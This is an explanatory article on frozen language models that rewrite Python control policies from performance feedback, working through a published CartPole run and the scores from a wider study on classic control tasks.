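# How language models revise the policies they write, using performance feedback

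## Policies written by language models, and how they go wrong

In automatic control and machine learning, a policy is a rule or program that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. Since about 2022, researchers have had large language models write such policies, usually as short Python programs. More recently, they have also shown the model how its policy performed and asked for a better one. Only the policy changes, while the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, stay the same. Carvalho and Nolfi (2025), in *Sensory-Motor Control with Large Language Models via Iterative Policy Refinement*, claim that this cycle finds and removes harmful rules that come from reasoning errors, hallucination or an incomplete description of the problem.

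### A policy and its score

A controller reads the room temperature once a minute and turns the heater on or off. "On below 19°C, off otherwise" is a complete policy because it gives an action for every possible reading. An episode is one run of a policy from a starting state until success, failure or a time limit. In this example, an episode is one night, from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

The reward is the score for each step. Say the controller earns one point for every minute the room spends between 18 and 22 degrees, and nothing for any other minute. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode:

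R = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T

where r_t is the reward at step t and T is the last step. A perfect night has a return of 540, and a night with two hours of overheating has a return of 420. (Textbooks often give later rewards less weight, but the plain sum is enough here.) A policy that copes with a mild night may fail on a frosty one, so experimenters usually run several episodes from different starting states and average the returns.

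### Why write the policy as code

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to get a policy without writing it by hand. An algorithm tries actions and adjusts the weights of a neural network so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. The resulting policy can work very well, but it is a large array of numbers. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, argue that people struggle to understand, verify or debug such a policy, but can read and fix a program and reuse parts of it.

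A good example comes from Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*. Their task was to swing a pendulum up and hold it there with a motor far too weak to lift it directly. The best program their system found comes down to two cases:

- within 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) of upright, action = 5 × angle − 0.9 × angular velocity;
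- anywhere else, full torque in the direction the pendulum is already moving.

The first line is a simple controller that catches the pendulum near the top, and the second works like pushing a child on a swing. An engineer who thinks the catch begins too early can change 0.5 to 0.4 and run the program again. The engineer couldn't make such an edit to a neural network, because no single weight represents where the catch begins. The language model that wrote the program is an equally opaque neural network, but it doesn't run while the pendulum swings. Bosio and Mueller describe this as moving the black box from run time to design time.

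Even a readable policy can be hard to understand. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents policies for ordering jobs in which a user can trace any choice through a few conditions. One condition compares a weighted sum of five quantities with zero. It is easy to trace, but explaining why it should be a good rule takes a paragraph, and studies with human readers have not yet been done. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that the field has no agreed definition of an interpretable policy. User studies have found decision trees easier to understand than neural networks, but a very deep tree can be harder to read than a compact network.

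Kohler and colleagues also distinguish between following the computation of one action and reading the whole policy. The difference matters for finding faults, because a trace of one decision omits every branch that did not run, and a bad rule may well be in one of those branches.

### The refinement loop

Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, gives the cycle of writing and rewriting as a formula. With words in place of some of the symbols, it reads:

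next policy = M(p, q(current policy, feedback))

M is the language model, p is the task description, and q is the prompt built from the current policy and its results. M is frozen, which means that its weights never change. The loop runs like this:

1. The model reads p and writes a first policy. This is the zero-shot policy, since the model has no results to go on yet.
2. A checker looks for code that will not run. In Gallego's version a parser blocks dangerous operations such as file access, and a 50-step trial catches crashes. If the code fails, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to three times.
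3. A simulator runs the policy for some number of episodes and records what happened.
4. The system builds q from the policy's code and the results. The model reads p and q and writes the next policy, which goes back to step 2.

In many versions the prompt in step 4 first asks for a reflection, the model's written analysis of how the policy performed.

Since M is frozen, anything learned in earlier rounds has to be in the prompt. The formula includes only the current policy and its feedback. Unless the designer of q also includes earlier rounds, the model has no record of a bad rule it dropped two rounds ago and may write it again.

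The choice of feedback also matters because a score alone doesn't identify what went wrong. You can't tell from a return of 420 whether the bedroom was too hot for two hours or too cold. Hu and colleagues therefore give the model evidence of the policy's behaviour along with the score, such as images or a sequence of states. They say this evidence helps explain why a policy got the score it did.

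Policies can also improve without reflection. Bosio and Mueller prompt a model with two high-scoring programs and an instruction to improve on them, discard the programs that score poorly, and repeat this for roughly ten thousand programs per run. Bad rules can disappear from such a search simply because the programs that contain them score badly, so a rising return is weak evidence that the model diagnosed anything. Distinguishing diagnosis from selection requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes.

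The main parts of the loop date from 2022 and 2023. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, showed that a code-writing model could turn plain-English commands into robot programs, given a few examples in its prompt. For the command to move right until an apple comes into view, the model wrote a loop that keeps the robot moving right while the detector finds no apple. They noted that people can easily modify and reuse such programs, but that nobody can tell beforehand whether a given response will be correct. Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, tried to get models to improve from experience by filling the prompt with records of past episodes, each labelled with its total reward, and asking for a better one. Over 100 further episodes, the models learned on average to keep a pole upright for longer, again with frozen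 weights. But the model chose every action itself instead of writing a policy that a person could read. Self-Refine and Reflexion, also from 2023, applied written feedback to text and reasoning tasks. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) credits Liang and colleagues with crystallising the idea of model-written robot policies, and lists successors that add feedback during execution or coordinate several robots. In July 2026, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested Anthropic's models and others on robots. Writing a Python controller was one of four standard set-ups in their simple control tasks.

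### Where bad rules come from

A maladaptive rule is one that lowers performance on the policy's own task. The direct test is to remove the rule, rerun the same episodes and see whether the return rises. Whether a rule is maladaptive depends on the rest of the policy. For example, "Heater off after six in the morning" does harm in a policy that barely keeps the room warm, but might help in one that overheats it.

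Such rules have three main sources. The first is reasoning error, where the model has the right facts but draws the wrong conclusion. Suppose that, according to the task description, the radiator stays hot after the heater goes off and warms the room by another two or three degrees. The model repeats this correctly in its plan, but then writes "heater on below 22" because 22 is the top of the comfortable range. The room then warms to 24 or 25 after the heater goes off.

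A hallucination is a statement or rule that the model presents as fact but that its prompt, its data or the world contradicts. For example, a task description gives temperatures in Celsius, but the model writes "heater on below 66" and adds a comment that the sensor reads Fahrenheit. The model converted the temperature correctly, since 66 degrees Fahrenheit is about 19 Celsius. But the readings are in Celsius, so they stay below 66 and the heater never turns off.

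A task description is underspecified when it omits something the model needs to choose the right action, so the model guesses. Suppose the description lists two actions, 0 and 1, but doesn't say which one turns the heater on. If the model guesses 1 and 1 actually turns the heater off, the policy will let a cold room get colder. Reasoning more carefully about the description would not have prevented this error.

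Guesses of this kind are often right, which makes the wrong ones easier to miss. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports measurements on prompts for language-model applications, not on control tasks like heaters and pendulums. On average, models correctly guessed an unstated requirement 41.1% of the time, and they performed 22.6% worse when a requirement was missing. Different prompts led to quite different guesses. Model updates also reduced performance nearly twice as much on unstated requirements as on stated ones, so even if one model guesses a policy writer's unstated requirements correctly, the next may not.

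The three sources overlap, and the same rule can be an example of each. The rule that sends 1 to heat the room began as a guess about a missing fact. If the model also writes a confident comment saying that 1 turns the heater on, the rule fits the definition of a hallucination too, because the model has presented something false as fact. Suppose the policy then runs for a night, and the log added to q shows the room cooling every time the policy sends 1. If the next policy still sends 1 to heat the room, the model has made a reasoning error, because it drew the wrong conclusion from evidence in the prompt.

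Whether an error comes from a missing fact, faulty reasoning or hallucination depends on what the prompt contained when the model wrote the rule, and the rule alone often doesn't show which it is. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. If the model lacked a fact, feedback that contains it may be enough. A reasoning error can persist however much data the model gets, if the model keeps drawing the same conclusion from it. Hallucination is hard to correct for a different reason, which is that a model that misreads the task description may misread the feedback too.

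### Deleted, overridden or dormant

Suppose the model's first heater policy is this:

```
if temperature > 24:
    heater on
elif temperature < 22:
    heater on
else:
    heater off
```

The first rule contains a slip, since its action should be "off". The second contains the reasoning error described above. When the radiator's leftover heat warms the room past 24 degrees, the two rules together turn the heater back on and keep it on until morning. After seeing the results, the model rewrites the policy. Three different rewrites would keep the room comfortable all night and bring the return to 540.

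The first is *deletion*. The new policy contains only "on below 19, off otherwise", and the bad rule is gone from the program.

In the second, *overriding*, the model puts a new rule at the top, "if the temperature is 19 or more, heater off", and leaves the old lines underneath. The program acts on the first condition that holds. Any room above 24 degrees is also above 19, so the program never reaches the bad rule. The bad rule can take effect again if a later rewrite changes the order or narrows the top rule, for example to "between 19 and 23".

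The third is *dormancy*. The model changes one number, the 22 in the second rule, to 19. The bad rule stays at the top. But the room now peaks at around 22 degrees, so the rule's condition, "above 24", isn't met until the first hot evening in July, when the room starts the night at 26 and the policy turns the heater on.

All three policies get full marks on the test nights, so the return doesn't distinguish them. Reading the program shows whether the bad rule was deleted. The overridden and dormant versions are harder to tell apart, because a log of which lines ran would show the bad rule idle in both. Since the policy is an ordinary function, it can be called directly with a reading of 26, without running the simulator or waiting for summer. The overridden version outputs "off" and the dormant version outputs "on", but this check requires someone to think of trying 26.

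## One pole-balancing run, from faulty rules to a full score

Carvalho and Nolfi claim that repeated refinement using scores and sensor data lets a model "identify and eliminate maladaptive control rules". A run can support either part of this claim without the other. The model has eliminated a bad rule if a later policy no longer contains it, but it has identified the rule only if it worked out that this rule was hurting performance.

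Most papers on refinement loops report scores and perhaps a final program, which let readers check elimination at best. Carvalho and Nolfi's appendix also includes long extracts from one run, with the model's reflections and some of the sensor data it was reflecting on. In this run, Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from 2024 with 72 billion parameters, had to balance a pole on a cart. Its average return rose from 49.85 to 116.1, then to 296.55, and then to the maximum of 500.

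### The task and the four prompts

A hinge joins the pole to a cart on a track. At every step the policy pushes the cart left or right, and it earns one point for each step the pole stays up. Imperial College London's *Why CartPole?* puts the standard simulation at 50 steps a second, so a return of 49.85 means the pole fell after about one second, and 500 means it stayed up for ten. The basic method is to move the cart towards the side the pole is leaning to, which brings the base back underneath it, as you would when balancing a broom on your palm.

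The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page documents the standard version, in which action 0 pushes the cart left, action 1 pushes it right, and the pole's angle is in radians. A model may well have memorised a solution to this version.

Carvalho and Nolfi therefore changed the numbers in their variant, CartPole*2. Action 1 pushes left and 2 pushes right. The policy gets four whole-number readings between −50 and 50: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity (how fast the angle is changing). Negative means left and positive means right. The episode ends when the position or the angle goes beyond 25 on either side. One unit of angle is about half a degree, and one unit of position is about ten centimetres. The new scale makes memorised thresholds useless, but general knowledge about balancing still applies because left is still negative.

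The task description deliberately leaves out the length of the pole and the strength of a push, so the model has to learn from results how much effect one push has.

Carvalho and Nolfi use four prompts:

1. The model reads the task description, reflects briefly and proposes an overall strategy. The strategy may depend only on the current readings and not on earlier actions.
2. The model reduces its reasoning to a list of IF-THEN-ELSE rules, with no commentary.
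3. The model turns the rules into a Python function, with a random push for any case that no rule covers.
4. After the episodes, the model sees its current strategy, the average return and the last 20 steps of one episode, along with earlier strategies and their scores. The prompt asks it to pick some observations, judge whether each action was correct and had the effect it expected, and then update the rules or start afresh.

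Prompts 2 and 3 turn the revised strategy into rules and then into a new program. Carvalho and Nolfi include the rules step because asking for Python straight away produced poor programs in early trials, although they don't give data for this. If a program crashes, the model gets up to ten chances to repair it.

### Nine rules, two in use

The zero-shot policy looks thorough. Its nine rules, in the order in which the program checks them, are:

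```
angle above 0               -> right
angle below 0               -> left
position 20 or more         -> left
position -20 or less        -> right
angular velocity above 10   -> right
angular velocity below -10  -> left
cart velocity above 10      -> left
cart velocity below -10     -> right
angle between -5 and 5      -> push against the cart's velocity
```

The function returns an action as soon as one condition holds. Every angle except 0 satisfies one of the first two conditions, so the program reaches the other seven only when the angle is exactly 0. Carvalho and Nolfi attribute the low first score to this.

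The fault is easy to miss in the model's plain-English strategy, where the nine rules read like considerations to weigh against each other. In the code, each rule ended the function when it applied, so earlier rules took strict priority over later ones, and the rules about angular velocity came fifth and sixth.

Both of the rules that run push the cart in the correct direction, towards the lean, but neither slows the pole as it swings back upright. Near the end of one episode, the pole was almost upright at −1 and swinging right with an angular velocity of 33. The program pushed left because the angle was still negative, which made the pole swing right even faster. Six steps later the pole was at 25 on the other side, and the episode was over. The fifth rule would have pushed right at that moment, but the program never reached it. Over 20 episodes, the pole stayed up for between 34 and 77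 steps.

The first fault in this run therefore came from the order of the rules, which the printed reflections never identify. The first reflection describes the policy as taking account of angular velocity and cart position. The written rules included both, but the rules that actually ran did not use them. The second reflection says that the conditions on cart position and velocity "often led to unnecessary movements" that destabilised the system, although those conditions had almost never triggered a movement.

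### What the model got wrong about its own results

Prompt 4 asks the model to go through individual observations, which makes its mistakes easy to check. The reflections contain plenty of them.

| Evidence | What the model wrote | What the numbers show |
|---|---|---|
| Angle −7 | The pole is tilting right | Negative means left |
| Angle −17, angular velocity 3 | After a left push, the tilt kept growing | The pole was already swinging back towards upright |
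| Angle 22, angular velocity 21 | The policy pushed left | The cart's velocity then went from −16 to −13, so the push was to the right |
| Last line of the log, angle 25, action "None" | The policy failed to act when it should have corrected | The pole had reached the limit, and "None" marks the end of the episode |
| The log as a whole | The angle became increasingly negative | The pole ended at 25 on the right |
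| A later log, position −1 throughout | The cart was near the boundary | The boundary is at 25 |

The software was partly responsible for the mistake about "None". The next prompt included a message that the model's earlier reasoning had produced an invalid action, "None", where a 1 or a 2 was required. The model concluded that this had probably ended the simulation, but the pole had already fallen, whatever triggered the message.

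The first reflection misreads a sign in one observation, which might do no damage, but it also gets the basic principle backwards, which is more serious. At angle −7, the model misreads the tilt as rightward and so rates a left push as correct. At angle −5, it correctly reads the tilt as leftward and rates a left push as wrong, on the grounds that the cart should move right to counteract the tilt. Both judgements follow from the principle of pushing against the lean, whereas the two working rules of the zero-shot policy pushed towards it.

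Both verdicts are nevertheless correct. In the first case, the wrong sign and the wrong principle cancel out. In the second, a left push was a mistake because the pole was swinging right at 29 and needed slowing. The model mentions this speed only as an additional point. Scoring the reflection by its verdicts alone would give it full marks on both.

Carvalho and Nolfi report errors of this kind in every replication, such as a model mistaking one sensor reading for another. They add that the errors did not stop the models from eventually finding optimal policies. The final score in this run is consistent with this, but the policy also included the backwards principle.

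### A rule that pushes the wrong way

After the first reflection, the model wrote a rule to push left when the pole leans right and its angular velocity is 5 or less, and a mirror-image rule for when the pole leans left.

This rule helps when the pole leans right but is swinging back to the left, for example at an angular velocity of −20. A left push then slows the swing and prevents an overshoot. The zero-shot policy lacked this braking. The rule does harm when the angular velocity is between 0 and 5, because the pole is leaning right and not coming back, and a left push makes it fall faster.

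The log of the episode that went with the 116.1 average shows the harmful half at work. These are its first six steps:

| Angle | Angular velocity | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | right |
| 10 | 1 | left |
| 10 | 6 | right |
| 11 | 2 | left |
| 12 | 7 | right |
| 13 | 3 | left |

Each right push reduces the angular velocity by four or five units and nearly stops the fall. A second right push in a row would start the pole back toward upright. But the angular velocity is now below 5, so the rule applies, the policy pushes left, and the pole speeds up again. This continues with small variations until the angle passes 25. In effect, the policy holds the angular velocity of a right-leaning pole at around 5, but it must be below zero for the pole to swing back.

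The return had still more than doubled, probably because of the useful half of the rule. A policy with a badly placed brake may well last longer than one with no brake. A score can rise even when a rewrite adds a harmful rule, as long as something else in the rewrite helps more.

The rule went through several versions before the end of the run:

| Rules | When they push left although the pole leans right |
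|---|---|
| Zero-shot policy | Never, at any nonzero angle |
| After the first reflection | Angular velocity 5 or less |
| After the second reflection | Angle 5 or less and angular velocity below 5 |
| After the third reflection | Angle 5 or less, chiefly with an angular velocity between 1 and 10 |
| Final rules | Angle 3 or less and angular velocity below −5 |

The second reflection put a broader rule first, pushing right at any angle above 5, which confined the harmful rule to a narrow band around upright. The third made the policy worse inside that band, because the left pushes now came mainly while the pole was falling to the right. It also specified that some of these pushes should come "with a slight delay", which is impossible for a policy that uses only the current readings. The final rules keep the useful half, the brake, and drop the harmful half.

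Carvalho and Nolfi are right that the loop eliminated a faulty rule in this run, though one of the loop's own reflections had introduced that rule. The printed reflections don't identify exactly what was wrong with pushing left. The model may have explained it after the third reflection's strategy and before the final rules, but their appendix omits the reasoning between the two. The final rules differ too much from that strategy to be a simple tidying-up of it.

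### Results next to the wrong rules

The model also had to reason from a log that doesn't match the strategy shown with it. The printed prompt for the third reflection gives the second reflection's strategy as the "current" one, alongside the 116.1 average and the log above. The first rule of that strategy pushes right whenever the angle is above 5. All 19 actions in the log were taken at angles of 9 or more, so all of them should be right pushes, but eight are left pushes.

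At angle 10 and angular velocity 1, for example, the current rules call for a right push, but the log has a left one. The rules from the first reflection, which the prompt labels the "previous" strategy, call for a left push there and also reproduce the other 18 actions. The log looks sound, because the cart's velocity rises by 3 after every right push and falls by 3 after every left push.

The prompt also pairs the "previous" strategy with an average of 49.85, but the 20 returns printed under the zero-shot policy's program confirm that this is the zero-shot policy's score. Both sets of results therefore appear next to rules that the model wrote one revision after the rules that produced them.

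This reading is based on the published excerpt, which doesn't show where the mix-up happened. The experiment's software may have assembled the prompts this way, or someone may have mixed up the pieces when preparing the appendix. Carvalho and Nolfi released the interaction logs, policies and code in *LLM-Robotics Article Supplementary Data*, so it should be possible to find out.

If the model received the prompt as printed, it had little chance of a correct diagnosis. The log is good evidence against the rule from the first reflection, but in the prompt it appears as the record of a different policy, which would have pushed right at every step and quite possibly saved the pole. The model should have pointed out that the actions don't follow from the rules. Instead, it wrote that the actions were mostly right pushes and that these had failed to counteract the growing angle, when in fact the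 right pushes had slowed the fall. So its next strategy pushed left while the pole was falling right.

The average return still rose. On this reading, the run accidentally tested whether the model could improve its policy using another policy's results, and it could. Its general knowledge may have been enough. In the second reflection, the model decided to simplify the policy and focus on the pole's angle and angular velocity, which is a good approach to this task whatever the log contains.

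A mismatch only in the appendix would be less damaging, because the model would have seen the right evidence. But it would still have misread much of it. The cart was far from the boundary under both sets of rules.

### The final rules

The last rules in the appendix come before a list of 20 episodes, each with a return of 500. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. If the angle is above 3 or the angular velocity is above 5, push right.
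2. Otherwise, if the angle is below −3 or the angular velocity is below −5, push left.
3. Otherwise, if the position is 20 or more, push right for a positive angle and left for a zero or negative one.
4. Otherwise, if the position is −20 or less, push left for a negative angle and right for a zero or positive one.
5. Otherwise, if the cart is moving faster than 5 in either direction, push towards the lean.
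6. Otherwise, push towards the lean.

These rules presumably earned the 500s, but the earlier mismatch is a reason for some caution. The appendix includes no observations from the winning episodes, so nobody can repeat the check that exposed the problem with the 116.1.

Carvalho and Nolfi say the policy improved because it came to use both the angle and the angular velocity, and to give priority to angular velocity. The first claim is plainly correct, but the second is only partly true of the final rules.

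Within 3 units of upright, a large angular velocity decides the action. Further out, whether it does depends on which side the pole is on. If the pole is at −10 and swinging right at 8, Rule 1 applies because of the angular velocity, and the policy pushes right, which slows the swing. In the mirror image, with the pole at 10 and swinging left at −8, Rule 1 applies because of the angle, and the policy again pushes right, which speeds the swing up. The policy starts slowing this second swing only when the pole is within 3 units of upright.

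Balancing a pole that leans left is the same problem as balancing one that leans right, so a policy that really ranked angular velocity first would treat the two alike. These rules treat them differently because each of the first two contains an "or" and the program checks the right-hand case first. The difference looks more like a drafting accident than the result of a diagnosis, though it evidently did not prevent a perfect score if these were the winning rules.

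Rules 3 and 4 are what remains of the zero-shot policy's rules for the ends of the track, and they may not steer the cart well. To bring the cart back from the right-hand end, a controller must first push it briefly further right so that the pole tips left, then push left to follow it. When the pole is upright, rule 3 pushes left immediately. This tips the pole right, and the policy must then push right, towards the edge, to catch it.

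In practice these rules hardly matter. Rules 1 and 2 cover every pole that is leaning or moving much. In the remaining cases, rules 3 and 4 give the same push as rule 6 unless the angle is exactly 0, and rule 5 never differs from rule 6. If the program has the random default specified in prompt 3, deleting rules 3, 4 and 5 would change its behaviour only when the angle is 0, the angular velocity is within 5 of zero and the cart is at least 20 units from the centre. The policy would then push at random instead of always in the same direction.

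The cart may never have gone that far out. Every position printed in the appendix's observations lies between −2 and 1, but those episodes all ended early, and a cart has more time to drift in ten seconds. Either way, these rules never change the score, so feedback gave the model almost no reason to revisit them, and they can stay in the policy indefinitely.

The run also provides little evidence about the third source of bad rules in Carvalho and Nolfi's claim, an incomplete description. They argue that a model can infer the missing facts from sensor data and from the effects of its changes. The log shows the most useful of these facts, that a single push changes the angular velocity by about four or five units. You could work out from this how wide a threshold should be, but the model never does so in the printed reflections. The thresholds in the first two rules shrink from 5 and 10 after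 the second reflection to 3 and 5 at the end, which could reflect a better sense of what one push does or could be ordinary trial and error.

### One run out of ten

Carvalho and Nolfi chose this run because it was the best of the ten they carried out with Qwen2.5 on this version of the task. All ten eventually reached 500, but this one had the highest zero-shot return, at 49.85. The average was 18.31 and the lowest was 8.70.

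At a score of 8.70, the pole falls in less than a fifth of a second, which suggests a policy that pushes the wrong way from the start. A run like that would test the claim more directly, because the model would have to find a harmful rule in the first program. In the published run, the zero-shot policy pushed the right way, and the clearest harmful rule appeared later.

This run shows that a model with fixed weights can go from a policy that balances the pole for one second to one that balances it for ten in three rounds of revision, despite repeated misreadings and a harmful rule it added itself. Measuring how often this happens, and how often such a rule survives to the end, would require a larger sample of runs that weren't selected for their results.

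Every score in this run was higher than the one before, so the loop never had to discard a bad revision and return to an earlier policy. The improvement within the run therefore came from rewriting rather than from selecting among revisions, although the run itself was selected from ten. Rewriting can help without any diagnosis of what went wrong if the model already encodes roughly what a good balancing policy looks like and each round is another attempt at writing one. Carvalho and Nolfi ran ablations that withheld the sensor data or the earlier strategies, but on a different task.

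## What the full control study measured

The published pole-balancing run was one of hundreds. Carvalho and Nolfi varied the model, the task and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, and ran each combination ten times. A CartPole run could last up to 100 rounds. In every run they measured how much the return rose, which is a narrower question than whether bad rules disappeared.

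### Models and tasks

The five main models were Llama 3.3, Mistral Large, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss:120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They have 70 to 123 billion parameters, and Carvalho and Nolfi ran them locally with the weights rounded to save memory. All five date from 2024 or 2025 and are older than the newest models Berman and colleagues tried on classic control problems in July 2026, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to how well a current model would do. The smaller gpt-oss:20b did much worse than gpt-oss:120b and appears mostly in follow-up experiments.

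CartPole came in two altered versions. CartPole\*2, the one in the published run, has new numbers for both the readings and the actions. CartPole\*1 changes only the actions, from 0 and 1 to 1 and 2, and leaves the readings in metres and radians. The other tasks were:

- Inverted Pendulum, which is again a pole on a cart, except that the policy chooses any force between −3 and 3 newtons and an episode can last 1,000 steps;
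- Acrobot, two linked bars that a motor must swing until the free tip rises above a target height;
- Mountain Car, in which a car must get out of a valley and up the right-hand hill, in one version with three possible actions and in another with a continuous force;
- Pendulum, the swing-up task that Bosio and Mueller also used.

These are easy tasks by the standards of robotics. Carvalho and Nolfi picked them partly because they are well understood and partly because every round requires several model calls and a batch of simulations. They say that success on these tasks doesn't show what the method could do with, for example, a simulated humanoid.

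### CartPole: first scores and best scores

For each run, Carvalho and Nolfi report the returns of the zero-shot policy and the best round. The table gives averages over ten runs at the temperature that worked best for each model and task. "Lowest best" is the return of the best round in the least successful run.

| Model | \*1 first | \*1 best | \*1 lowest best | \*2 first | \*2 best | \*2 lowest best |
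|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 74.45 | 484.46 | 352.35 | 71.24 | 495.80 | 470.30 |
| Mistral Large | 8.78 | 429.50 | 52.90 | 41.54 | 415.19 | 124.95 |
| Qwen2.5 | 43.05 | 425.31 | 66.85 | 18.31 | 500 | 500 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.60 | 495.78 | 473.75 | 18.57 | 472.46 | 376.65 |
| gpt-oss:120b | 344.32 | 500 | 500 | 245.99 | 500 | 500 |

The gains are large for every model. Qwen2.5's first policies for CartPole\*2 dropped the pole after 18 steps on average, but all ten runs eventually reached the maximum of 500. On CartPole\*1 it began higher and finished lower, with seven runs reaching 500 and the others stopping at 66.85, 275.95 and 410.25. Perhaps the whole numbers between −50 and 50 in CartPole\*2 are easier for a model to reason about than the fractions of a radian in CartPole\*1. But with only ten runs of each, a split at least as uneven as ten against seven would turn up about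 one time in five even if the two versions were equally hard.

Mistral's results on CartPole\*1 are the best evidence in the study that the loop removes harmful behaviour. Its ten zero-shot policies all scored between 8.60 and 8.85, so close together that the programs may have been nearly identical. Random pushing usually keeps a standard pole up for about 20 steps, so these policies were worse than random, presumably because they consistently pushed the wrong way. Every run later got rid of whatever was tipping the pole over. The least successful run reached 52.90, and the average best score was 429.50.

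The source of the fault is less clear. In standard CartPole, action 1 pushes right, but under the new numbering it pushes left. If Mistral reproduced the standard convention and wrote "leaning right, action 1", the program would push the wrong way. That would be a hallucination, because the prompt contradicts it. The fault could equally be a reasoning error about which way the cart should go, like the backwards principle in Qwen2.5's reflection. Either fault would make the pole fall in nine steps, so the result doesn't distinguish them. The recovery doesn't show that the model identified the fault either, because there are only two directions and the obvious thing to try after a nine-step failure is the other one.

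Carvalho and Nolfi take Qwen2.5's low first scores as a sign that the new encodings kept models from reciting a memorised solution. That is reasonable for Qwen2.5 but less convincing for gpt-oss:120b, which wrote a perfect policy on its first attempt in four of ten runs on CartPole\*1. That version keeps the original units, so a remembered controller needs only new action labels. On CartPole\*2, where remembered thresholds are useless too, the best of gpt-oss:120b's ten first attempts scored 486.1.

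The prompt omits the pole's length and the strength of a push, but those four perfect first attempts scored 500 before the model had seen any data from which to infer either fact. A policy can evidently balance this pole without them, so the model need not have inferred them in a run that climbs to 500. Testing the claim about incomplete descriptions requires a task where the missing fact matters.

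### Testing the winners over 2,000 episodes

A return of 500 in the loop is an average over only 20 episodes. Suppose a policy drops the pole from one starting state in twenty. The chance that it gets through 20 episodes without a failure is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so it would earn a perfect score more than a third of the time. The study's robustness test uses 2,000 episodes. The same policy would fail in about 100 of them, and nobody could mistake it for a flawless one.

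Carvalho and Nolfi report robustness separately from success and learning time, which is sensible because a loop can quickly find a fragile policy. But if the 2,000 new episodes start from the same narrow range of states as the old ones, they won't test rules for conditions that never arise, such as the published run's rules for the ends of the track. Only calling the policy directly would test those rules.

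### Tasks where the first policy nearly always fails

On the remaining tasks, Carvalho and Nolfi tested only their two strongest models. They ran each model at two temperatures and reported the scores from the better temperature. Higher scores are better on every task, even when the scores are negative.

| Task | Qwen2.5, first | Qwen2.5, best | gpt-oss:120b, first | gpt-oss:120b, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
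| Acrobot | −500.00 | −108.24 | −500.00 | −77.30 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 5.05 | 829.66 | 12.45 | 738.58 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | −56.26 | 62.22 | −99.90 | 94.81 |
| Mountain Car, discrete | −200.00 | −166.24 | −200.00 | −111.54 |
| Pendulum | −1,334.76 | −911.81 | −1,725.44 | −190.31 |

To compare tasks with such different scales, Carvalho and Nolfi use an improvement ratio:

(best score − first score) / (top score − first score)

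The top score is the task's maximum if it has one, and otherwise the best result from any of the paper's experiments. On Inverted Pendulum, where the maximum is 1,000, gpt-oss:120b closed 0.73 of the gap and Qwen2.5 closed 0.83. This was the only one of the five tasks on which Qwen2.5 did better. On Pendulum, gpt-oss:120b closed 0.96 of the gap and Qwen2.5 closed 0.35.

The first scores on Acrobot and discrete Mountain Car are the lowest possible. The agent loses a point for each step until it reaches the goal, so an average of exactly −200 on Mountain Car means every zero-shot policy used all 200 steps in every episode. (According to the study's appendix, an Acrobot episode ends once the total falls below −100, but a first average of −500 fits only the usual limit of 500 steps.) These scores don't help in choosing between policies, because a car that almost reached the top gets the same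 −200 as one that never moved.

The models escaped anyway, gpt-oss:120b more fully than Qwen2.5, so something other than the score must have made the difference. The sensor data could have shown the car rolling back down the hill, the model could have learned in training that a weak car has to rock back and forth to build up speed, or a rewrite could have worked by luck. The average returns don't show which explanation is right. They do show that a single rewrite can replace a hopeless strategy with a good one, which is an advantage over small random adjustments.

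### Why Qwen2.5 stalled on Pendulum

The Farama Foundation gives the reward for each Pendulum step as

reward = −(θ² + 0.1 × angular velocity² + 0.001 × torque²)

where θ is the angle from upright in radians. The best possible reward is zero, for a bar standing still at the top with no torque. A bar that hangs motionless gets −π², about −9.87, and over the 200 steps of an episode that adds up to −1,974.

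The first policies from gpt-oss:120b averaged −1,725.44, not much better than a bar hanging still would score. Its best rounds averaged −190.31, better than the reinforcement-learning result of about −263 that Carvalho and Nolfi use for comparison. Qwen2.5's best rounds averaged −911.81, or about −4.6 per step, which is what a bar frozen 122 degrees from upright, well below the horizontal, would score. That average covers ten runs, so a few may have done well, but as a group they didn't solve the task.

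Carvalho and Nolfi attribute much of the problem to the limited data the model receives. Each reflection uses the last 20 steps of one episode, less than 1% of the data. Those steps are useful on CartPole, because a failed episode ends with the pole falling and the last 20 steps show how it happened. But a Pendulum episode runs for 200 steps whatever the bar does, so the last 20 may not include the decisive mistake, which could have come in the first 50.

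This can't be the whole explanation, since gpt-oss:120b was given the same 20 steps and did well. In a follow-up on Pendulum, Carvalho and Nolfi gave gpt-oss:20b and gpt-oss:120b 5, 20, 50 or 100 steps, with ten runs for each setting, and 20 steps gave the best results. They suggest that long stretches of raw numbers can distract a model from the task, but they still expect larger models and harder problems to need more than 20 steps.

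The follow-up varied the amount of data rather than its relevance. If the extra steps always came from the end of the episode, as the 20 did in the main experiments, even the 100-step prompt left out the first half, when a good policy swings the bar up. Twenty steps from the moment a swing-up fails might be more useful than the last hundred. Carvalho and Nolfi suggest selecting informative samples as future work.

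### The sign of the torque

Pendulum also provided the direct test of underspecification. Bosio and Mueller's program pushes the bar in the direction it is already moving. Writing a policy that does this requires knowing which sign of torque turns the bar which way, and the original prompt didn't make this clear. If a model gets the sign wrong, its policy brakes every swing and the bar ends up hanging near the bottom. The first scores from gpt-oss:120b are about what a policy with the wrong sign would get, though many other faults would produce the same scores.

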